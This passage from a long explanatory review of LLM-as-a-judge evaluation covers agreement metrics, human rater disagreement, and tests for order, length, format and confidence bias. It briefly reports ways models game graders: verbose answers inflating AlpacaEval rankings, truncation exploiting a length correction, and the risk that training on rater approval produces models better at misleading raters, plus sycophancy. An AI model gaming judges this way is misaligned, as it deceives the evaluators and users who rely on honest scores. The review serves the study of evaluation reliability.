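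A model judge can agree with human experts on most outputs and still miss most of the bad ones, if bad outputs are rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had every model judge the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 per cent of it invalid, because it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that the student had not written. Most of the model judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback.

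A grader with those two rates would agree with the experts on about 91 per cent of the feedback. One that passed everything would agree on 92.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception among the 14, catching 53.5 per cent of the invalid feedback but passing only 83.8 per cent of the valid, for about 82 per cent agreement. A team choosing by agreement would therefore reject the grader that found the most errors. Kappa would hardly help, since it is about 0.24 for the lenient grader and 0.22 for Gemini. To choose, the team needs both error rates and has to decide whether it is worse to give a student wrong advice or to throw away good advice.

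Adding more graders did not solve the problem, because they tended to miss the same errors. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2 per cent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever four graders objected raised this to 30.9 per cent and passed 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback. However, the team needed the experts' labels to find that threshold. The study covers a single task, and its newest graders date from 2025, so later ones may catch more. Researchers can use the two error rates to correct a judge's average score, as a later section explains, but the rates may no longer hold once someone has selected outputs or trained a model for high scores.

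### When the human raters disagree

All of these figures are calculated by treating the human labels as correct, but people disagree with one another and even with themselves. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gave its raters some questions twice, and they repeated their first answer 82 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often collect several ratings of each output and combine them into a pooled label, such as the majority verdict or the median score. If the judge matches the pooled label more often than the raters match one another, it seems to have reached or passed the human level. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from several such studies that well-prompted graders are "at or above the inter-annotator agreement ceiling" in subjective domains.

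Comparing a judge's agreement with the majority of raters to the raters' agreement with each other favours the judge, because pooling removes some of the raters' errors. Suppose each rater answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Two raters will agree 68 per cent of the time. The majority of three raters will be right about 90 per cent of the time, so a judge exactly as accurate as one rater will agree with that majority 74 per cent of the time, six points more often than two raters agree with each other.

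This mismatch is easy to find in practice. The sycophancy judge had a kappa of 0.78 with the raters' consensus, while pairs of raters averaged 0.58. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took more care than most papers, with 135 items per grader and labels from five domain experts. Its graders' kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 fell within the range for pairs of experts, but the graders' kappas measured agreement with the majority label, while the experts' measured agreement with one another.

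He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, a study from November, measured how much the choice of human baseline matters. They took three software engineering benchmarks for which the original researchers had published every rating:

| What people rated | Items | Raters per item | Best judge in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of what a piece of code does | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
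| Commit messages, the notes programmers attach to a change | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

Raters scored the summaries for content, conciseness and fluency, and the commit messages for how well they explained what had changed and why. He and colleagues sorted the items into high, partial and low consensus. For the commit messages, high meant that all six raters gave the same score, and low meant that the scores were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. Half of the messages had low consensus on the "why" question, which the overall agreement figure of 0.69 (Krippendorff's alpha) did not show.

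To make the comparison fair, they held out each rater in turn and measured that person's agreement with the median of the others, so that the judge and the human were both compared with a pooled label. The best original judge then scored below the humans overall in all nine comparisons (counting Java and Python summaries separately), by 0.03 to 0.30. On readability, Mistral Large had seemed to beat people, 0.28 to 0.23, but a held-out rater scored 0.40. With only 124 items, that difference could be chance.

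Model judges seem to outperform humans on items that human raters disagree about. On low-consensus "why" ratings, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40. Most of that gap arose because GPT-4 was compared with a median and the raters with individuals. A held-out rater's agreement with the median was 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was not statistically significant. When GPT-4 was also compared with individual raters, it had a small but significant lead of 0.07.

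Even with a held-out baseline, the raters' agreement on contested items has to be low, because an item counts as contested when these same raters disagree about it. Some of the disagreement will be a slip by one rater on an otherwise clear item. The judge's scores played no part in choosing the items, so the selection does not lower the judge's agreement in the same way.

He and colleagues used two controls. Six people had rated the commit messages, so the team used three of them to identify contested items and the other three to measure agreement, averaging over all 20 ways to split the group. GPT-4's lead on the "why" question shrank to 0.03. The code summaries had only three raters, too few to split, so the team treated one rater as the judge, used the other two to identify contested items, and checked whether the first rater also seemed to beat them.

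On the content of contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo originally led the human baseline by 0.43 in both programming languages. In the control, the human "judge" had the larger lead, at 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. Such a lead is therefore not evidence that a model judges disputed cases better than people do. It doesn't prove the opposite either, since nobody knows the right score for these summaries.

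Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, showed no consistent gain over the original judges, and neither did two methods that combine ratings from several agents. On summaries whose content all three human raters had scored identically, the newer models' agreement with that score was only 0.52 to 0.68. The human figure of 1.00 is inflated because the team selected these summaries for perfect agreement. But when the team repeated the test on commit messages with a rater who had no part in the selection, GPT-4 was still significantly worse than the human. The multi-agent methods did about as well as a held-out rater only on the readability task.

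For teams that need a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement:

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - C_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - C_i)$$

For item $i$, $D_i$ is the judge's average distance from the human scores, $C_i$ is the humans' average distance from one another, and $R_i$ is the expected distance for a scorer who guesses at random but uses each score as often as people do. Random guessing gives an HCA of 0, and human-level agreement gives 1. If all scores from 1 to 5 are equally common, an item with human scores of 5, 5 and 5 gets a weight of 2, one with 4, 4 and 3 gets 0.67, and one with 1, 3 and 5 gets 0. A judge that gives a 4 to each of the first two has an HCA of 0.60. The weights keep disputed items from dominating the result, but HCA therefore barely reflects how the judge handles them. He and colleagues recommend reporting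 those items separately and having people review them.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

Raters sometimes disagree about items that have no single right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three reasons why ratings vary in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Raters may understand the item differently, make a mistake, or find two answers reasonable and have to pick one. Most rating forms allow only one choice, which makes these cases hard to tell apart.

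Suppose raters must label 100 online comments as toxic or not toxic. The raters think either label is reasonable for 40 of the comments, but they call all 40 toxic when forced to choose. One judge also regards the 40 as borderline but calls them not toxic, and it labels the 60 clear comments correctly, so it agrees with the raters 60 per cent of the time. A second judge calls the 40 toxic but mislabels 10 of the clear comments, so it agrees with the raters 90 per cent of the time. Standard validation would favour the second judge, even though it is the only one that mislabelled clear comments.

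Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters and judges select every label they find reasonable, which gives the first judge a perfect match in this example. Adding a "maybe" option does the same for a yes-or-no question, provided the instructions say when to use it. When they tested five commercial models on real comments, the judge chosen by the usual method was substantially worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Someone still has to decide how to treat borderline comments. A forum might delete any comment that a fifth of its users would find toxic, while a researcher estimating how common abuse is might set the threshold at half.

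### Deciding whether a model can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether a team can stop hiring human raters and use a model judge instead. A team can't determine this from a kappa of 0.7. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the remaining raters. For each item, the model scores a point if it matches the remaining raters at least as well as the person does, and the person scores a point if they match them at least as well as the model does, so both score when they tie. The model beats the person if its share of points is clearly higher than the person's share minus a margin, which allows for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it beats at least half the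 raters after a correction for running several tests.

Suppose the model earns a point on 84 of 100 items and the person on 90. The model wins with a margin of 20 points but not with a margin of 10, because 100 items are too few to establish that the true shortfall is less than 10 points when the observed one is 6. Because the margin can decide the result, researchers should set it before they see the data.

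Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets, but this is less encouraging than it sounds because they tried up to 24 combinations on each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 18 models and 20 datasets, found that models passed in 35 per cent of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each pairing raised this to 47 per cent. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

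The newer test also works when different people rated different items, as is common with crowd workers. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement among the three falls. By default, it allows the model to increase disagreement by up to 10 per cent. Because the test uses Krippendorff's alpha, it should detect a model that never reports a rare fault. Such a model could pass the original version, which simply counts matches, though Calderon and colleagues describe an adjustment for datasets where one label dominates.

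Both tests measure how well the model's judgments match the raters'. If all the raters make the same mistake, the tests will pass a model that repeats it and may fail one that corrects it. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a small group of raters, such as the only ones who speak the dialect in question. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group when that matters, and using it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any shared opinion to preserve.

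### Checks that do not depend on trusted labels

If the human labels are weak, researchers can create some ground truth by planting errors. They take a reply that experts accept, change one thing to make it wrong, and check whether the judge rates the altered reply as worse. For the parent of the feverish toddler, the altered reply might recommend twice the dose on the label. Nobody has to agree on how good the original was, because the altered version is certainly worse.

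Judges that do well on ordinary outputs can fail this check. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which graders' median agreement with experts was 83 per cent. In one of the studies it covers, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with human raters when checking medical concepts fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. As with the tests for harm graders, the set also needs harmless cases, such as a changed name or a reworded sentence.

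Planted errors are limited to mistakes the researcher can think of. A doubled dose, for example, is more clear-cut than most real mistakes. A judge that catches 45 of 50 doubled doses has a specificity of about 90 per cent for that error, but may still miss advice that is wrong because it ignores something the patient mentioned three messages earlier. Errors from past failures make better test cases when a team has them.

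Another easy check is to give the judge the same output several times. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that model graders' scores varied so much between runs that in the worst case they were almost arbitrary. A single score from such a judge is weak evidence about an answer, although averaging several runs helps. Passing this check shows that the judge is reliable, but not that it is valid. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

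Researchers can also test whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own rubric scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this for Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a model grader compares each answer with a baseline model's. They had four graders score correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. A regression predicted the verdict from the five scores:

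$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight the grader appears to give that criterion. The error term $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the criteria do not explain. The team also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever formula fitted better.

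For GPT-4o-mini, 26 per cent of the variation in verdicts remained unexplained, compared with 71 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it reasoned before answering and around 90 per cent when it did not. Some of this may be legitimate, because graders were told to consider which criteria mattered most for each question, and a single set of weights cannot capture that. Still, it is hard to defend a verdict as a measure of the stated criteria when it has almost nothing to do with them.

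Scores on most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, as if the graders had formed a general impression and used it to score every criterion. None of this was visible in the published ranking. After the benchmark converted the verdicts into Bradley-Terry ratings, the same regression explained almost all of the variation. Teams can avoid the first problem by computing the total from the rubric scores in code, as HealthBench does, instead of asking the grader for an overall verdict, but this doesn't help if all five scores reflect the same general impression.

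The most convincing check is to wait for the outcome. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang did this for research ideas in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either a person or the model. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

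Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, which were novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The later scores are still opinions, and with 43 projects some of the difference may reflect how well each researcher did the work. But the later reviewers had experimental results, while the earlier ones had to guess whether an idea would work. The earlier reviewers were also experts, and measuring how closely they agreed with one another could not have revealed that they were overrating the model's ideas.

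## Testing for preference for length, format and confidence

Researchers can look for a shared bias directly, by changing something that should not affect the verdict and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Presentation order

The simplest version of the test is to show a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, its choices are inconsistent, and the researcher can see this without knowing which answer is better. With human raters, it is best to show the two orders to different people, because someone who has just compared two answers will remember them.

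Zheng and colleagues ran this test in 2023 and found that most model graders favoured the first answer. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) repeated it on a much larger scale, with 15 graders, 22 tasks and over 150,000 evaluations. The bias was not due to chance, and it varied considerably between graders and tasks. It depended little on length but strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers, and it grew as that gap narrowed.

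Small models can be very inconsistent judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts 25 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 76 per cent for Llama 3 8B, which is more often than picking at random would have.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on MT-Bench and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50 per cent. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not always better. The difference was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but 8.3 for GPT-5.4. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest order biases, but a careless check could favour them because they were cheap and gave almost the same verdicts when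 asked again.

Choosing the first position about 50 per cent of the time does not rule out order effects, though. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four graders compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. In one prompt layout, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 11.3 per cent of the pairs, and whichever came second for 12.3 per cent. Its verdict therefore changed with the order for almost a quarter of the pairs, but the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so it chose the first position 49.5 per cent of the time. Researchers should therefore report how often verdicts change when the order is swapped, as well as the overall preference for one position.

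The favoured position also depended on the prompt's layout. In seven of the eight combinations of grader and layout, graders tended to pick the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after.

The usual correction is to run both orders and give each answer half a win when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments but cancels out any position preference on average. Calling every conflict a tie and then marking ties as wrong gives the judge no credit on these pairs. If one answer really is better, one of the two conflicting verdicts must be right, so a judge that sees a single random order will be right about half the time on the same pairs.

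Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, a separate paper with the same main title, found that the effect of this rule depended on the benchmark. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, where human raters could also declare a tie, the rule raised five graders' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On 200 comparisons from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, it lowered every grader's agreement, with GPT-4o's falling from 73.4 to 62.3 per cent.

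When Zarei and colleagues changed a simple request for the better summary to let the judge declare a tie itself, order disagreement rose in six of the eight combinations. DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie for only one of 1,200 pairs in one layout, yet its disagreement rose from 53 to 70 per cent, so the mention of ties had changed its other verdicts.

The tie option worked better when graders judged one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis of each summary first. Adding both the tie option and the written analysis cut disagreement by 44 to 65 per cent compared with judging by criterion alone. That baseline was unusually poor, but the combination also beat a simple forced choice in seven of the eight cases. However, the same summary won in both orders only 9 to 29 per cent of the time, and most comparisons ended in ties. Ties may have been the right answer, since the summaries were very similar,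 but Zarei and colleagues had no human labels to check this.

### Length

A preference for longer answers is harder to detect, because longer answers are often better. The test is to make an answer longer without improving it. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with repeated lists and found that all the graders they tested sometimes preferred the padded versions, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others.

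This weakness mattered on early model-graded leaderboards such as AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 compares each of a model's answers to 805 instructions with an answer from a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval's developers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because human raters had also tended to prefer longer answers. But once the leaderboard became popular, model developers could raise their models' rankings by making them wordier.

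*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a prompt can change a model's win rate. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50 to 64.3 per cent, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9 per cent.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length. They fit a regression to the grader's verdicts:

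$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\mathrm{sd}(L_m - L_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve that Bradley-Terry also uses. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the model's general advantage. The middle term is the effect of the difference in length, $L_m - L_b$. The tanh makes this effect level off, since increasing the difference from 900 to 1,000 words should matter less than increasing it from 100 to 200. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the middle term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

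A simpler version of this correction needs only arithmetic. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 questions:

| | Pairs | A's wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| A's answer is shorter | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |

A wins 54 per cent of comparisons only because it writes the longer answer more often. The longer answer wins 70 per cent of the time, whether or not A wrote it. If the comparisons where A's answer is longer and those where it is shorter have equal weight, A's win rate is (70 + 30) / 2 = 50 per cent.

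Equal weighting becomes imprecise when one group is small. If A were shorter in only 20 of the 1,000 pairs, those 20 verdicts would count as much as the other 980, and the margin of error would grow from about 3 points to about 10. Equal weighting also treats a difference of five words the same as a difference of five hundred. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, scores from the regression changed less than equally weighted scores when models were asked for longer or shorter answers.

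With the regression, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent as the requested length varied. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase could be due to chance, since it is based on 38 models. Arena users may also be swayed by surface features.

Using regression to correct win rates for length creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression treated the losses as an effect of short length and raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. Penalising large length effects reduced this to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

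Even without cheating, the estimate needs both long and short answers from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If a model always writes more than the baseline, the data cannot show how it would do at equal length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23 and 29 per cent when only the requested length changed.

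A more basic objection is that a longer reply can contain more useful information. Listing the warning signs makes a reply to the parent of the feverish toddler both longer and better, and a correction for length may remove some of the credit the reply deserves for including them.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, answer this in part by splitting the quality of an answer $z$ to a question $x$ into two components:

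$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. It is estimated with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

Repeating GPT-4's answers three times tripled their length without adding information, and the copies won less than half the time against the originals. Asking for more detail raised both the information mass and the win rate, while asking for brevity lowered both. GPT-4 as a grader therefore seemed to reward added content rather than length itself. But added content can be irrelevant or false, and entropy, which measures information mass, does not distinguish a useful fact from an invented one. When GPT-4 compared two answers about whether a tweet was offensive,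 it chose the one with more than 500 words of discussion, while human raters preferred the much shorter one.

Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers of similar length from the start. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, so that each answer could face a reference from its own band. They then compared the grader's win rates with those from human raters, for GPT-4 answers written with three different prompts:

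| Prompt asked for | Human raters, usual reference | Grader, usual reference | Grader, length-controlled | Human raters, matched reference | Grader, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detail | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detail, relevance and logic | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The human raters disliked the brief answers even more than GPT-4 did, so a preference for length is not unique to model graders. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) also found that crowd workers preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive.

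Hu and colleagues treat the gap between the length-controlled figures and the first human column as evidence against the regression. This is a little unfair, because the regression estimates preference at equal length and those raters saw answers of unequal length. The regression still differed by 2 to 10 points from the human raters who saw matched references, while the matched grader differed by about 1. But matching doesn't penalize verbosity, because a model that takes 900 words to answer a yes-or-no question is compared with an equally long reference.

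Researchers can also control the length of the answers directly. Zarei and colleagues had each model revise its summary until it was close to 10 per cent of the article's length. The longer summary won 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner before the revisions and 57 per cent after them. This method suits summaries, which often have a word limit, but repeated revision can change the content, and the result may not apply to the answers a model would normally write.

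The direction of length bias now varies between graders. Soumik took 50 answers and had a model expand them to nearly three times their length, mostly with filler. A score of +1 means the grader always preferred the longer version, and −1 means it always preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. With 50 pairs, Claude's score amounts to a difference of only six verdicts. When the longer answer was more complete, all five graders chose it over a version cut to 40 per cent of its length in 88 to 100 per cent of cases.

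These figures come from the revised version of the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The first preprint reported that every grader preferred shorter answers, because the first answer in each pair was assumed to be the longer one. That was true in only 34 of the 50 pairs.

Results for the same grader can differ greatly between tests. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 graders, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest preferences for padding in Soumik's test. This may be because the answers in their test differed in quality as well as length, so there were fewer close cases where padding could change the verdict. A team should run the padding test on its own grader, with its own instructions and type of answer. It should also track the length of answers during training, since even training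 on rubric scores can make them longer.

### Format

Researchers can test for a format preference by writing the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. Soumik scored this preference the same way as length, with each version shown in both positions. The scores in favour of markdown were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Format had a larger effect than length on every grader except Llama.

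Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. To check this, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-4o and 73 to 97 per cent for the other four graders. Two people are too few to establish how much formatting readers want, but the gap between them and most of the graders is large.

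The most direct correction is to convert every answer to plain text before judging it. This loses information when the layout is part of the answer, as with a table of doses by weight or the indentation in a Python program. A team can then score content from the plain text and readability from the original, and report both scores. Telling the grader to ignore formatting takes less work, but the team has to rerun the test to see whether the instruction worked.

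### Do the corrections improve the verdicts?

A correction that makes a grader less biased on test pairs does not necessarily make it a better judge. Soumik compared nine methods partly to test whether it does. The table shows agreement with human labels for a simple request, for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and for a combined method that uses reasoning, a five-part rubric and both presentation orders, and records a tie if the two orders produce conflicting verdicts.

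| Grader | MT-Bench: simple | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: simple | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
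| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The combined method made Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the cheaper graders, the best grader on MT-Bench, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. On LLMBar it made three of the five graders worse, again partly because LLMBar never counts a tie as correct. Reasoning before the verdict was safer, since it never lowered agreement on either benchmark.

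Higher agreement did not mean less bias. With the combined method, Claude's agreement on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone reduced this preference to 0.49, which is still large. No method consistently reduced the preference for longer answers. A team that checks only agreement could conclude that it had fixed its grader and then choose a system for its formatting.

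### Confidence

An answer's tone can affect what a judge notices as well as what it prefers. Hosking and colleagues tested this by having language models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions varied how complex the language was, and some answers had no special instruction.

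The experiment used 1,500 answers. One group of crowd workers rated their overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The workers checking for errors had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers then checked 300 of the answers carefully themselves, or about 60 for each style. After they excluded refusals, the share of answers marked as containing a factual error was:

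| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found factual errors in the cautious answers more than half as often as the researchers did, but in the assertive answers less than a tenth as often. They marked the assertive answers as the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes, but this does not explain why the workers missed so many more of the errors in assertive ones. The researchers knew what the experiment was about and had only about 60 answers per style, so their exact rates are uncertain.

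Carelessness among the raters is unlikely to explain this result. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included some replies to the wrong prompt, and the crowd workers rated them lower than the real ones over 97 per cent of the time. But the workers also marked these replies as less factual, although a reply about the wrong topic can be accurate. Their overall impression of a reply seems to have influenced how they judged each kind of error.

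People also tend to like confident answers. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious answers got the lowest quality scores. The correlation doesn't establish which causes which, since good answers may sound more assured. But if raters reward confidence, training on their approval could produce models that are better at misleading them, a risk discussed in a later section.

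To test a judge for this bias, a team can write a correct answer and an incorrect one, each in a confident and a hedged version with the same facts. For the feverish toddler, the correct versions would be "Do not give her aspirin" and "It might be best to avoid aspirin". A good judge should prefer the confident one, because the risk is well established. The incorrect versions would be "Half an aspirin is fine" and "Half an aspirin is probably fine". The judge should mark both as wrong, and the first as worse. If it misses more errors in the confident versions, tone is affecting its checks.

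One correction is to break each answer into separate factual claims and have the judge check these without seeing the original wording. This removes the confident tone but also legitimate expressions of uncertainty. A team that wants to measure honesty therefore has to check separately whether the answers' confidence is well calibrated, using questions with ground truth.

### Explanations that convince without informing

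Explanations can give an answer the same undeserved credibility. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's justification helps raters tell right answers from wrong ones. They call this error verifiability and measure it with

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_{\text{TP}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FP}})$$

Each $v$ is the raters' accuracy when they can see the justification. The first two terms cover right answers that a rater accepted (TP) or rejected (FN) when seeing the answer alone. The other two cover wrong answers that a rater rejected (TN) or accepted (FP). A rater who believes every justification gets 1 on both kinds of right answer and 0 on both kinds of wrong answer, so the overall score is 0.5 no matter how often the model is right.

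In the human part of the study, 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths and reading test each judged 16 answers to competition maths problems, eight with a justification and eight without. Their accuracy was 80.9 per cent with justifications and 83.6 per cent without them. The difference was only four judgments out of 152 in each condition, so the justifications may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

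Three model graders seemed to benefit much more, improving from 55.0 to 84.8 per cent. However, the researchers had chosen half the problems because a grader had got them wrong without a justification. When the graders could reason for themselves, they reached 85.0 per cent without seeing any justification.

The researchers then used the graders to score justifications from seven models on five benchmarks. More accurate models tended to have lower error verifiability, mainly because the graders caught fewer of their wrong answers. Stronger models probably make their remaining mistakes on harder questions, which could partly explain the result. Still, it gives reason to doubt that better models will be easier to judge.

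Making the justifications clearer did not reliably help. Rewriting them as numbered steps, in formal language or in simpler words lowered error verifiability in every test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and had mixed effects elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the answers the model was least confident in to sound uncertain, but the gain was typically below 0.02. Hedging every answer generally worked at least as well as hedging selected ones, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

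Adding new information helped. On maths problems, a model compared each answer with alternative answers to the same question and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed, which raised error verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08. This did not work consistently for factual questions. For those, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text, which raised error verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09. Evidence also helped the raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment. These checks cost more than rewriting, and raters may trust a wrong flag just as they would a wrong justification. Error verifiability can only be measured where the right answers are known, so a team with open-ended questions would have to test its raters on other questions and hope that the result carries over.

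## Testing for preference for agreement and for the judge's own work

Human raters may prefer a reply that agrees with them, and a model grader may prefer a reply it wrote itself. A researcher can test for bias toward length, format or tone by rewriting an answer, but rewriting does not reliably remove these two preferences, because they depend on who reads the answer or who wrote it.

### Human raters and agreement

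Much of the work on whether human feedback rewards sycophancy builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used a regression on these features to predict which reply the crowd workers had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but the effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

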